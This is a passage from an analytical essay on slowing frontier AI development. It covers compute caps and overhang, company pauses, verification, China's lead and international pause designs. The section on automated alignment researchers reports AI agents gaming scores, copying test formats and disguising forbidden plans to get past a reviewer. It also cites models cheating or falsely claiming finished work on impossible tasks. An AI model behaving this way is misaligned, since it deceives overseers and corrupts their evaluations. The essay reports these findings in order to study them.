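| After 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| After 3 years | 1.8 years | 0.5 years |

Developers would reach the first capability after two and a half years through better methods alone, while the cap was still in force, so the stockpile would make no difference. They would reach the second almost as soon as the cap ended. The third would follow about six months later, and most of the original delay would be lost. An overhang is therefore a weak objection to a cap meant to hold off a danger expected within a year or so, but a strong one if the danger is several years away and governments plan to lift the cap all at once.

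This is close to the worst case. A company can't connect 36 times as many chips immediately, because it needs power, fast networks and engineers who know how to keep such a large training run going. Some of the chips would also be serving customers who had come to depend on them. Companies might buy fewer chips during a cap if they couldn't use them to train larger models, although demand for inference could keep their orders high.

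Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes an overhang that accumulated without any pause. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and people had stored vast amounts of text in digital form. AI companies could use both, and the industry grew very quickly. The example supports the idea that unused resources can feed a sudden acceleration, but companies took years to use them. After a cap was lifted, companies would start with chips designed for AI and experienced staff, so they could probably move faster.

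Supporters of a long halt reply that governments can prevent a stockpile by limiting chip production as well as training. The delay of about 1.8 years estimated for a cap without a stockpile would then last after the cap ends. Governments could also raise the cap in steps, which would avoid a sudden jump even if chips had been stockpiled.

A percentage cap leaves a smaller overhang because companies put part of each year's new chips into research. Raising research's share of compute from 15% back to 64% would multiply research compute by 4.3, equal to about six months of progress at the normal rate of 15-fold a year. A 60-day waiting period leaves hardly any overhang, because when it ends the company can use only one new model and perhaps some ideas its researchers had saved for it.

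### What the companies have done so far

In the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful outputs), slowed development more broadly and suspended work on Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the legal problems of coordinated slowdowns. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because it had found that Astra was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to tighten its security and run more safety tests. The testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway.

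Pausing one large run for a few weeks, as with Anthropic's pretraining, probably delayed later models by much less than a few weeks. The broader slowdown may have delayed OpenAI more, because it affected the research that normally continues during such a pause.

No particular incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay, according to Freedom Bunker, which also reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is consistent with Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days, because a company can give up a good part of its lead in released products while hardly changing the date at which anyone builds dangerous AI.

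Anthropic has also held back finished models. It kept its Mythos model from wide release between February and June 2026, and has since suspended the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. Such delays protect the public from misuse, but ChinaTalk doesn't count them as pacing because they don't slow the growth of capabilities. The company can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one unless a waiting period also applies.

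The 14-day waiting period is the only one of these steps that directly limits the use of a new model in capability research. Anthropic would have to maintain it throughout the acceleration to produce the modeled 37-day delay, but the company calls the waiting period an experiment. If rivals did not adopt it, one of them might reach superintelligence first, in which case the world would gain less than 37 days.

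#### What outsiders can check

Anthropic kept releasing models while it talked about slowing down. Tech Trenches lists releases of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Anyone can check public release dates, but they don't show whether Anthropic had begun its next training run.

The pretraining delay is much harder to verify. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run start. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed. However, Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its share sale filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Outsiders cannot confirm the dates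 from either document.

The public can't verify OpenAI's training pauses either, because it can't see whether a cluster is training a model, running one for customers or standing idle. Embedded evaluators could check a pause against the company's internal records if they had access to all the relevant systems and permission to publish what they found.

Without such access, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is following the 14-day rule. Anthropic also decides which projects fall under the exemption for safety work. An evaluator would have to find out what the new model was doing on every cluster and judge whether any of that work would make later models more capable.

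*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a rule that doesn't mention compute, such as a delay in internal use, needs audited accounts of how a company uses its chips. Otherwise, a company could obey the rule on the chips that auditors watch and break it on others. Lifland wants companies to start publishing these accounts before they agree on any limit, so that they can prove they are keeping a promise to slow down. Audited accounts would also show how much compute each company had shifted away from capability research, which is a better basis for estimating the actual delay than the announced length of a pause.

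## What safety research and governments could do with the time

Audits could confirm that a company has moved its chips away from capability research, but a delay lowers the risk only if people get useful work done before it ends. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants frontier companies to spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He had thought the models of 2023 were too weak to study usefully, but by September 2026 he was calling current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

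Some of this work takes time that extra computing power can't replace. A security team has to find the ways a thief could reach a model's weights, rebuild the systems involved, and then let outsiders try to break in. Testers also need time with a finished model, and a few more weeks might have helped those who couldn't determine whether Astra was safe.

Research in which each step depends on the last gains the most from a delay. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* presents the argument that some problems need one person to think deeply and combine many ideas, which has historically taken decades. A company can't speed up such work by hiring ten people and dividing the thinking among them.

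### Laws that take years

Governments usually act more slowly than companies. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

The European Parliament, for example, adopted the EU's AI Act in March 2024. The Act includes duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 an amending law postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If a two-year delay in frontier AI had begun on the day of the vote, it would have ended more than a year and a half before companies had to comply with those duties.

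These duties mostly concern how organizations use AI, and legislators chose to postpone them, so the example is weak evidence of how fast a government could act in an emergency. But it suggests that governments may not make good use of extra time, because they may postpone their own deadlines.

One way around this is to tie the length of the delay to the government's progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, calls this a regulatory pause. David Manheim, a participant, proposed an agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. It would approve small systems quickly and check frontier models for dangerous abilities, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Development would stop only until the agency was ready, as in the temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. This means development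 could resume before anyone knew how to tell whether a model was safe.

### How many years alignment needs

Amodei thinks one or two well-used years could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland writes that making it very small requires many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues have considered the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which he calls nebulous, and still don't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence.

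Both claims could be true. If two years of work cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, that would be a great reduction, but few people would call the remaining 10% very small. The conflict arises because Amodei also says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland notes that the second essay hardly mentions international coordination, and infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Amodei doesn't say this outright, but if he believes it, he must expect the necessary research to fit into the short time American companies could gain without China's cooperation.

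Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about AI risk in a personal capacity, says they think people at current levels of intelligence shouldn't even try to align superintelligence. They would rather use a halt to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve the problem later. If they are right, a delay of a year or two would mainly postpone the disaster, because researchers would be no more able to prevent it after the delay than before. A short delay could still help if it gave governments time to agree on a longer one.

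Carlsmith expects their plan to take more than a decade. Scientists would first have to learn how to enhance intelligence biologically, then create the enhanced people, who would still have to do the research at the speed of a human brain. Detailed computer emulations of human brains could work much faster, but Carlsmith thinks the technology is quite far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working on it directly.

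#### What each side has to assume

The number of years needed depends on how much work remains and how much of it AI can speed up. Suppose alignment would take N years at today's pace, and AI can speed up a fraction p of the work by a factor of k. The time needed is then N × (1 − p + p/k) years. The next table uses made-up values for N and p and sets k to 20.

| Research needed at today's pace | AI speeds up 50% | AI speeds up 90% | AI speeds up 99% |
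|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.3 years | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 30 years | 15.8 years | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |

Amodei can expect success within a year or two only if he assumes either that fairly little work remains or that AI can help with nearly all of it. His second essay suggests that he thinks the remaining work is manageable. He writes that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Companies already do all of these things to some extent and could do them better.

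Lifland's position requires less optimism about how much AI would help. If thirty years of work remained and people had to do a tenth of it at their own pace, that tenth would take three years, however fast the AI became. The slow part could well be the deep thinking described in the essay on technical philosophy. An AI that could do this thinking itself would remove the bottleneck, but researchers would have to decide whether to trust its conclusions.

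Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the calculation because it assumes that today's researchers would eventually finish the work. Their colleagues at MIRI also consider handing it to AI an irresponsible gamble. In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that AI can do alignment research well, which therefore counts against both Lifland and the MIRI researchers.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

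In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the small models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

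Four agents first surveyed the published research on a fault. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code. If it approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best methods. They could not train on the tests or have the small model imitate a stronger one.

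The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed. Raising a model from 40% to 70% on a test, for example, would close half the gap. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge, or ability to follow instructions.

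The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models also generally behaved better in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had merely taught the models to pass particular tests.

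#### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without failing the checks on the model's other abilities. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals.

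Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favored the agents. The people submitted an idea and never learned how well it worked, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its advantage was probably luck. The researchers therefore see the study as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

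The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a human idea, and this result is harder to explain away. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the human researchers, so a company could afford a great many such runs.

#### A test on a stronger model

In an early trial on a frontier-scale model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

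This result comes closest to what companies hope for, a weaker model helping to align a stronger one. But the difference in capability was small, and Sonnet had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final figure. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training because it used only about 2,400 examples. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, since the normal training has to address far more than ten faults.

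#### Cheating and slow experiments

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some agents wrote training data that copied the format of a test, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that tried harder to score well might tamper with the scoring.

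Chen and colleagues also expect harder faults to slow the research. Some may appear only after an agent has worked on its own for days. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a team can complete 48 half-hour experiments in a day but only 73 five-day experiments in a year. More chips would let the team run several long experiments at once, but it would still have to wait five days before building on any of them. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Extra time would be especially valuable for this kind of research.

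### Why known faults don't settle the question

The agents succeeded on problems for which people had already written good tests. Chen and colleagues point out that agents would have no such test for a fault that is new, or that was too minor in earlier models for anyone to have measured. They didn't check whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that frontier models normally undergo.

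In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body for AI risks, examine a plan in which today's AI agents help to establish that the next generation is safe. That generation then does the same for its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. At each step, someone must estimate how likely it is that the new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, which no test can settle. They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if every agent is honestly trying to help.

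Researchers can't put a very powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply. Experts can be consistently wrong about this. If developers train AI agents to produce research that experts approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones experts don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

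The evidence is also hard to combine. Suppose that three safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all three pass it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they share the same flaw. Agents built from the same model and trained on the same data are likely to share flaws, so a large body of their research could look much stronger than it is.

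Scientists usually correct their errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, and physicists later gave up the idea because of new experiments and theory. But a wrong conclusion about superintelligence might lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Current models also behave worse when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. So the low rate of cheating in Anthropic's study may not hold for harder research.

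Two approaches might help with tasks that people can't check. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to the rest, or break hard judgments into parts small enough to check. Nobody has shown that either works well enough.

Anthropic's study makes it more plausible that AI can speed up a large part of alignment research, which supports Amodei's view. It provides much less evidence about whether people could trust the final judgment that a superintelligence is safe. If that judgment has to proceed at human speed, Lifland's estimate of many years is easier to defend.

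### When to spend a limited delay

If the world can get a pause of only a year or two, it has to choose when to use it. In what Alexander calls the surgical pause, companies would continue until just before they could build dangerous AI, then stop for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed. In his example, China is two years behind, so the pause lasts just under two years. The leading company could in theory do this alone by giving up its lead.

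The reason for waiting is that researchers learn more from more capable models. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, thought theoretical work done before such models existed, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took.

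A surgical pause requires people to know when AI is about to become dangerous and how large their lead is. According to Astral Codex Ten, its supporters recommend being very conservative about both, which would mean starting earlier and stopping for less time than seems ideal. Starting early wastes some of the delay on less informative models, but if the pause starts late, the dangerous system could already exist. Faster progress makes timing errors more serious. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, a six-month error is equivalent to a year's error at the earlier pace.

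The case for stopping now has become stronger since 2023. Amodei praises current models as objects of study, which weakens the main reason to wait for better ones before pausing. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to gain time for negotiations. Carlsmith adds that more capable AI may help more people make biological weapons and defenses may not keep up, so the world could be in more danger during a pause that starts later.

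There is still a serious argument for saving some of the delay for later. If the US paused today without China, it could use up its short lead before researchers have the models they most need to study. They would also lack the expert-level AI that Plan A relies on for alignment research. The argument is much weaker if China pauses too, because the length of the pause would no longer depend on the US lead.

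Carlsmith would have developers meet a safety standard before each new stage of development, and let the authorities adjust the standard if, for example, unapproved projects were catching up. He thinks it is misleading to picture one pause followed by an unchanged race. Under his proposal, nobody would have to choose a single right moment to stop. But the authorities would need a trustworthy way to approve each new stage, so each time they would face the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

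### When restraint is worth it

Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety research takes time, even if AI does nearly all of it. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next generation safe, they will fail. He therefore wants governments to be able to slow AI down before they are certain they must.

To estimate how long a delay would be worthwhile, he imagines a world in which everyone complies and governments end the restriction sensibly. Even there, delay could do harm, because a safe superintelligence might prevent deaths and other disasters. He puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points, for someone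 concerned mainly with humanity's survival, or by about 1 percentage point, for someone concerned with the lives of people alive today.

Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily meet his test for at least a few years, while they solved the easier problems, but perhaps not for decades. The test depends mainly on how fast the risk falls. A year of work that reduced the risk from 20% to 15% would pass comfortably. If the risk stayed at 90% after a year of research, the delay would have gained nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consider the danger extreme and still see little value in a short delay, while someone who puts the danger at only 5% could support a two-year delay that halved it.

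For the same reason, Carlsmith opposes very strict conditions for ending a halt, such as a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. Once further research lowers the risk only slightly each year, waiting for certainty could do more harm than good. He also disagrees with advocates who would give up alignment research and work only for a ban. He doubts that governments could keep up a ban for decades, and if it ended early, the world would need whatever the researchers had learned.

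He is less confident about restraint in the real world, where its value depends partly on what rivals do. He gives the example of two countries, each able to build superintelligence. One believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival is going to race, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country might well prefer to wait even without a treaty to force it.

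Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each country wants to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would do better to race whatever the other did. Carlsmith concludes that a government that assumes its rival will race may bring about the race it fears. His example works only if both governments take the danger seriously, since one that thinks the risk is imaginary may race regardless.

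## China's position and enforcement

The length of a delay determines who has to agree to it. A company acting alone can hold back for weeks, or perhaps a few months, before an American rival passes it. The US government could bind every American company at once, but the delay could then last only as long as their lead over China. Amodei accepts this limit. In a September essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules could gain at most a year or so, while international agreements could gain years and potentially decades. A halt of decades would need the agreement of China and most other countries, because companies could otherwise move their chips and researchers to countries that hadn't signed.

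### How large the lead is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, who put the lead at "only six to nine months". The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months. Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the lead, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for this.

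All these figures describe China's position while it can follow American companies closely. ChinaTalk, using a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that China would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, which IFP estimates distillation shortens by about six and a half months.

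The compute part of the estimate is consistent with the growth rates used earlier for the three-year ceiling. If a year of normal progress equals a 15-fold increase in compute, a 16-fold advantage is worth a little over a year. The distillation part is much weaker because it relies on a few pieces of evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model, and other researchers' estimates vary widely.

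ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another, because distillation is only one way to benefit from following American companies. Chinese companies can adopt efficient methods that American companies have already tested. They can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less. They can also steal secrets, read researchers' blog posts or hear about promising ideas through gossip.

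Some people think Chinese companies keep up mainly because a chip shortage has made them more inventive. Moonshot, for example, told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ChinaTalk accepts that China has produced important efficiency methods but doubts that they explain why the gap between Chinese and American companies is small. American companies can run more experiments, and they can also copy Chinese discoveries.

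Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to stop distillation, in part by hiding their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic has early evidence that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Gray-market sellers already offer access to Claude in China. Coding is especially hard to protect because much of the work happens on the customer's own computer, where the model's actions stay visible. A Chinese company can record those actions, test the resulting code and train on whatever works. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so China may be closest to the United States in the area where a slowdown is most urgent.

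### What a slowdown would do to the lead

ChinaTalk considers two ways American companies might slow down. In one, the government limits their research compute or their use of AI in research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

The IFP figures can illustrate this. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so a 13-month lead implies about 3.25 months per doubling. The research cap that Larsen and Dean modeled would cut a company's research compute by a factor of about 4.3, or slightly more than two doublings. That would remove about seven months of the lead and leave about six. If Chinese companies still closed half of the remaining gap by following, the actual lead would settle at about three months, which is less than the difference between some estimates of today's lead.

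In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies develop models at full speed but wait longer to release them. If China gains six months by learning from American models, and American companies keep each model private for six extra months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the countries might then hardly change, and the real gap could even widen. But delaying releases, like Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, would do little to postpone the most dangerous capabilities.

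Both forecasts depend on how much China gains from following, and on whether it can keep following by other means. A company that withholds its models from customers can still have them stolen. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from secure against a hostile government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might get it almost immediately afterward. A company that slowed down and used the time to improve its security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most.

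#### The new limits on rented chips

The United States is also trying to reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute but about a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models.

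The six months in that title refer to a lead in compute, and the lead in capability would probably grow by less. If China lost a third of its frontier compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise by half, which amounts to only about two months at 3.25 months per doubling.

The effect on individual companies could be much larger. VOA reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, expected in November, might be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Tencent's president has admitted that its model training will slow down, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips,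 while smaller companies have less in reserve.

How long this lasts depends on enforcement and on Chinese chipmakers. Middlemen might lease computing power in other countries, such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on its Ascend processors. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

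### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, while its rival runs at a fraction r. The gap then shrinks by r − s months each calendar month, so if r is larger than s, the lead lasts L/(r − s) months. The leader falls 1 − s months behind its original schedule in each of those months, so by the time the rival catches up, the leader has been delayed by L × (1 − s)/(r − s) months.

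The table is an illustration. It assumes that both speeds stay constant and that the slowdown ends when the rival draws level.

| Lead | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | How long the lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0% | 100% | 7 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 50% | 100% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 50% | 75% | 28 months | 14 months |
| 13 months | 50% | 100% | 26 months | 13 months |
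| 13 months | 50% | 75% | 52 months | 26 months |

If the rival continues at full speed, the leader can delay AI development only by the length of its lead, however sharply it slows down. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but adds less delay each month. A longer total delay requires the rival to slow down too.

With a seven-month lead and American companies at half speed, a two-year delay would require Chinese progress to fall to about 65% of normal. A three-year delay would require about 60%. The United States doesn't currently have the 13-month lead assumed in the rows that look more promising. It would have to build that lead by preventing China from following, while the slowdown was using it up.

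In its forecast, the AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted completely, China would take about a year to catch up. With a US lead of seven months, that means Chinese companies would advance at about 58% of their normal speed (7 ÷ 12). If American companies only halved their speed, China would slow down less, because it could still learn from new American models. If its slowdown were also half as large, it would advance at about 79% of its normal speed, and the delay gained would again be 12 months.

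The United States could probably delay AI by several months to a year on its own, but a delay of two or three years would require an unusually large lead or a much sharper slowdown in China than the AI Futures Project expects. The government would also be reluctant to use up its whole lead. If it wanted to stay three months ahead, it could use only four months of its seven-month lead. It could speed up again if China came too close, provided it had good information about China's progress.

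A year might still be worth having. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and good domestic regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These numbers are rough guesses. The group prefers an international agreement because the remaining risk would be enormous.

How much a pause reduces risk also depends on when the lead is used. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause that uses up 12 months of lead but delays the end of a period of rapid AI progress by less than 12 months, because of the overhang. A pause at the start of that period adds 0.028 to the model's measure of accumulated risk while everyone waits, and later reduces it by 0.201. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and disappears if it starts at about month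 13. This favors using the lead early, though the result assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If risk rises faster than that, the rush to catch up after a pause could be more dangerous than in the model.

#### Whether any lead would seem large enough

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, doubts that a larger lead would persuade American officials to slow down. People in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could pace AI development more comfortably, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough. She thinks they often confuse China's ambitions or resources with actual capability, and still fear losing despite repeated evidence that Chinese models are months behind.

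If she is right, measures to widen the lead might never produce the slowdown they are meant to permit. Amodei's plan runs this risk because it relies on export controls to gain time. A government could avoid the problem by deciding in advance how much of its lead to keep and how to use the rest.

### The hardwired pause

No plausible American lead is long enough for the United States to halt alone for ten years, so a halt of that length needs China's agreement and some way to check compliance. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed one design, which they call a hardwired pause, in a working paper in early October 2026. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarize the design for general readers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They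 write that a global pause on frontier training is feasible and could last a decade or more.

Governments would first stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models quickly but lack some operations that training requires. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the older ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

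The strictest kind of inference-only chip has a particular model, including its weights, built into its circuits. Mint, which carries the article in English, notes that such chips already exist but have limited appeal because companies often replace their frontier models. A pause would remove that drawback, but a company that found a fault in a hardwired model might have to replace the chips. The researchers would allow some training-capable chips in "scientific preserves" under international control, for declared and transparent research.

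Like the MIRI draft, the plan takes advantage of how few companies can make advanced chips. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors in its lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and describes a complete stop to new production as feasible in the worst case. A secret factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build.

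The researchers consider only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too. William Fithian told Nautilus that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing to pause together. The researchers also concede that policymakers may lack patience, that a poor count of existing chips could ruin the plan, and that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolies.

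American export controls could gradually weaken this kind of enforcement. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia thinks they may speed up the adoption of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If China eventually built its own complete chip supply chain, other governments could no longer stop its production by controlling a few foreign suppliers. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories, which makes an agreement with China even more important.

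### A limit based on breakout time

Another design, which appeared shortly before the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, borrows from the nuclear deal with Iran. That deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, an interval known as the breakout time. If Iran had broken the deal, other governments would have had about a year to notice and respond.

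For AI, the breakout time is how long a capable team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, which might mean one capable of full recursive self-improvement or of helping someone create a new lethal virus. The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. Governments might need only one year, but the true breakout time could easily be a third of the estimate, so an estimate of three years would still leave them enough time.

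Governments could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the limit on model capability or the limit on how many chips each organization may have. They could therefore allow stronger models if they limited chips more tightly. They would adjust both limits as conditions changed, and might order companies to destroy the weights of their strongest models.

A better AI model helps researchers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a country enrich the rest any faster. The last part of the work on a dangerous model could therefore take much less time than the first. It is also much harder to judge how close a country is to a dangerous model than to a bomb. Physicists know how much uranium a bomb requires, but AI researchers disagree by years about when self-improvement will begin.

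The proposal might also prohibit some of today's models from the start. It assumes that full self-improvement is one to two years away at the current rate of progress. Even if companies destroyed their best models, people would still have open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are about six to eight months behind. Getting from those models to full self-improvement would take roughly 18 to 32 months at the current pace, so governments would probably have to restrict chips as well to be sure of a breakout time of at least two years.

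### Testing the two designs

A hardwired pause makes large-scale cheating difficult at first. Fithian told Nautilus that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A country would have to disguise a similar effort as some other use of the chips for months. Efficiency gains would make cheating easier every year. The following illustration starts from 100,000 chips and five months, and shows how many chips someone would later need to match Astra in the same time.

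| Yearly gain in training efficiency | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 30,000 | About 13,000 | About 1,700 |
| 2 times | 12,500 | About 3,100 | About 100 |
| 3 times | About 3,700 | About 410 | About 2 |

If training efficiency tripled every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a hidden Astra-sized project would need fewer than 1,000 chips after a little over four years. They are unsure intelligence services could find that few. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the project would still need more than 1,000 chips after ten years. The hardwired proposal's ten-year length is therefore plausible only if progress in training methods slows a great deal. The proposal partly accounts for this by stating that the length depends on efficiency gains.

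The table makes cheating look easier than it would be. Two chips would hardly have enough memory to train such a model. A cheater would also gain less from matching Astra than from surpassing it, and a project with ten times as much training compute would need ten times as many chips.

#### Chips that already exist

Both designs require governments to find most of the chips already in use. Fithian thinks this is manageable because the chips are expensive and are recorded in sales contracts and tax returns. But even a good census could miss enough chips to matter. If inspectors missed 1.5% of a country's million advanced chips, 15,000 would remain. At today's efficiency, those chips would take almost three years to repeat Astra's training. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years they would take less than four months.

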